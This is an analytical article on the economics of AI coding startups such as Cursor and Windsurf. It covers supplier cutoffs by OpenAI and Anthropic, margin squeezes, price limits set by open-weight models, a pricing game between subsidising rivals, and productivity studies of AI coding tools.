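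Cursor had raised about $3.4 billion, by Sacra's figures. Its owners, including its founders and staff, received SpaceX shares worth $60 billion, almost 18 times as much. SpaceX's shareholders, rather than Cursor's customers, repaid the people who had covered Cursor's losses. The $60 billion is a transfer, like the price of a subscription. It was based on what SpaceX expected from the combined business, which may not turn out to be worth that much.

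Cursor promised its customers that SpaceX's chips would bring "more capable models at lower cost". If that happens, the sale will have created value as well as transferring it. Granda was more sceptical and read the deal as an admission that xAI was far behind its rivals. Granda also argued that Cursor's best protection was letting customers choose whichever model worked best, and warned that SpaceX would probably push them towards xAI's Grok models.

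### OpenAI's cutoff and its reversal

Customers nearly lost some of that choice because of a supplier's decision, not SpaceX's. On August 28, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated those terms. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI kept existing models available during the notice period but said it would withhold new ones.

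OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week. The agreement also adds protections covering how SpaceX can use the models and their output, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), confirms the reversal.

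OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex, so it also had a commercial motive for the cutoff. However, the new protections fit its stated reason, and a company that only wanted to weaken a rival would have had little cause to sign a new deal. OpenAI also stood to lose sales. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Neither side has published the new prices, so it is hard to say who came out ahead.

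Even after a cutoff, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by buying tokens directly from OpenAI. A startup that sells below cost could even gain from this. The customer in the example would pay OpenAI $24 and the startup $20, and the startup would make $18 a month instead of losing $6. At a total price of $44, a customer who valued the service at $60 would still gain $16, but one who valued it at $22 would cancel.

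### What happened to Windsurf

Windsurf, a smaller code editor, had much less warning. In June 2025 its chief executive said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look for tokens from other sellers and asked some customers to supply their own access.

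OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July Google hired part of Windsurf's team, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest. Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $82 million by then, according to Asplund. Anthropic's models returned to the editor after the sale.

In both cases a model company objected to the startup's new or expected owner, not to the price the startup paid. Cursor's contract gave it 76 days' notice, which was long enough for its new owner to negotiate, and Cursor never lost the models it already had. A startup can forecast token prices correctly and still lose access to models, so the notice period in its contract matters as well as its margin.

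### What decides who keeps the value

A supplier that also sells to the startup's customers can charge less than the startup and still make money. In the example, tokens that cost the startup $24 cost the supplier $8. With the same $2 of other costs, the supplier breaks even at $10 a month and the startup at $26. At any price in between, the supplier earns a profit and the startup makes a loss. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. Garfinkle describes Cursor's position similarly, as paying retail for models that Anthropic gets wholesale.

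Yet a supplier may earn more by leaving the customer to the startup. It makes $10 if it sells direct at $20, but $16 on the startup's order, because the startup's investors add to what the customer pays. A supplier would give up the extra $6 only if it expected the arrangement to end or wanted to be able to charge the customer more later. Anthropic had a reason to expect that its orders from Cursor might shrink, because Cursor was working on its own model.

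A startup keeps more of the value when it can easily move its product from one model to another, because suppliers have to compete for its orders. But it has to pass that value on to its customers if they can switch products just as easily. Both were true of Cursor. ABI Research names free choice of models as one of the things that set Cursor apart, but all six developers and founders whom Garfinkle asked about AI coding tools used more than one, so they could shift work away from Cursor without learning a new tool.

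Open-weight models limit what a supplier can charge. Suppose the product is worth $60 to the customer when it runs on the supplier's best model and $45 when it runs on an open-weight one, and that the open-weight tokens cost the startup $6 a month. The better model adds $15 of value, so it isn't worth more than $21 to the startup, even if the startup could charge customers for the whole difference. A supplier that asked for $24 would lose the order. In general,

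highest token bill = cost of the open-weight tokens + extra value of the better model.

If open-weight models improved until the gap was only $5, the limit would fall to $11 and the supplier's margin to $3.

The limit can keep prices down even if few companies use open-weight models, because suppliers may cut prices to stop customers from switching. That could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their prices in 2026 even though so few businesses on Ramp used such models, although the two were also competing with each other. The limit is probably still high for the hardest work, since Anthropic could hardly have charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 if customers thought a free model was nearly as good.

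Building on an open-weight model also takes money. A small startup can run one as it is, but turning it into something like Composer requires scarce engineers and many chips. IDC (2026) argues that secured chip capacity determines who can compete in the most advanced models. Cursor secured that capacity by selling itself. ABI Research expects the sale to threaten the independent companies that rented computing to Cursor, such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, so part of what Cursor saves may be revenue that they lose.

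A company with more money can also wait longer for its competitors to give up. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, about forty times as much as Cursor. One investor told Garfinkle that Anthropic was "trying to drown out Cursor". That claim reflects a rival startup's position and may be exaggerated, but the arithmetic of the margin squeeze suggests that Anthropic could have done this without selling at a loss to most customers.

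### Why rival startups all subsidize

Startups with similar costs face a different problem. Suppose two of them share 1,000 customers, each of whom costs $26 a month to serve. Each startup can charge $30 or $20 a month. If they charge the same price, they get 500 customers each. If only one charges $20, it gets 900 and the other gets 100. Each startup expects $25 in later profit from each customer it has at the end of the month. The table shows one startup's profit or loss for the month plus the later profit it expects.

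| | Rival charges $30 | Rival charges $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $30 | $14,500 | $2,900 |
| Charge $20 | $17,100 | $9,500 |

Each startup does better charging $20, whatever its rival charges. So both charge $20 and get $9,500 each, although they would get $14,500 each if both charged the higher price. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

When both startups cut their price from $30 to $20, they are $10,000 a month worse off between them and the 1,000 customers save $10,000, so the zero-sum reading fits exactly. The lower price creates value only if it brings in people who wouldn't have paid $30 but who value the service at more than it costs to provide.

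The outcome depends heavily on the $25 that a customer is expected to be worth later. If that value is below $18.50, a startup no longer gains by undercutting a rival that charges $30. If it is below $8.50, the startup does better charging $30 even when its rival charges $20. Between those two figures, both charging $30 and both charging $20 are stable, and at $20 each startup subsidizes only because the other does. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because once both had raised their prices, neither would want to cut them again.

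If the later profits never come, the two startups will each have lost $3,000 a month for nothing. A startup that expected this would do better to charge $30 and keep 100 customers, for a profit of $400. Its investors might be unhappy, because it would seem to be losing the market for as long as the subsidy lasted.

Competitors can't legally agree on a price, but they can watch each other's prices. Cursor and Replit began charging more for heavy use within two days of each other in June 2025, and GitHub followed a year later. So startups and their larger rivals can get out of the dilemma, at least where customers will accept metering. The flat-rate plans that OpenAI and Anthropic still sell make this harder, because the supplier in the example earns $10 at a price of $20 and so doesn't face the dilemma.

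### Whether customers gain more than they pay

Someone who pays $20 for a service presumably expects it to be worth at least $20, but the payment doesn't show whether it is worth $22 or $60. Larger bills are better evidence of value. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that over 3,000 customers each paid Cursor at least $100,000 a year, and many businesses kept using AI coding tools after suppliers began to charge by use. But a manager can approve a large bill without knowing whether the tools saved any work.

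Experiments are a better test, because they compare similar work with and without AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom were randomly given GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks, though the plausible range is roughly 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced programmers gained more.

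Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for the research group METR. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and when AI was allowed they mostly used Cursor. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, so customer satisfaction is weak evidence that a product saves time.

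The tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), programmers from the original study took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the range of plausible results still included a small slowdown. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the gain look smaller than it was. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much current tools help programmers, but it is still a reason to doubt people's own estimates of that help.

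For professional programmers, even a small gain would cover an ordinary subscription. If a programmer costs an employer $10,000 a month, a $20 plan pays for itself by saving 0.2 percent of their time, and covering the full $26 cost takes 0.26 percent. A heavy user who reached Uber's cap of $1,500 a month per employee would need to save 15 percent. If AI cuts coding time by 18 percent but coding is only half the job, the saving is 9 percent, or $900 a month, which is far more than $26 but well short of $1,500.

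These calculations assume that the time saved goes into something useful. Garfinkle reports Cursor's estimate that its tools write 150 million lines of code a day for businesses, but more code is not itself a benefit, and somebody has to review and maintain it. The experiments also measured tasks or hours, not revenue. They support the view that many coding customers on cheap plans gain more than they pay, but it remains quite uncertain whether customers with the largest bills do.

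The evidence on what consumers gain comes mainly from surveys. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated that American users would want $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. Few of ChatGPT's users pay for it, but they can still value it this much because most people can get what they need from a free version. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $98 probably overstates what a company could charge.

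The survey also measured the value of all generative AI together, whereas a startup sells one product among several. Suppose a customer values a startup's coding assistant at $60 and a rival's at $58, and the rival charges $20. The customer would gain $38 from the rival's product, so they will pay the startup no more than $22. They benefit a lot from AI, but the startup can't cover its $26 cost. The consulting firm that refused Cursor's $1.5 million renewal seems to have been in a similar position, since it expected to spend far more with Anthropic.
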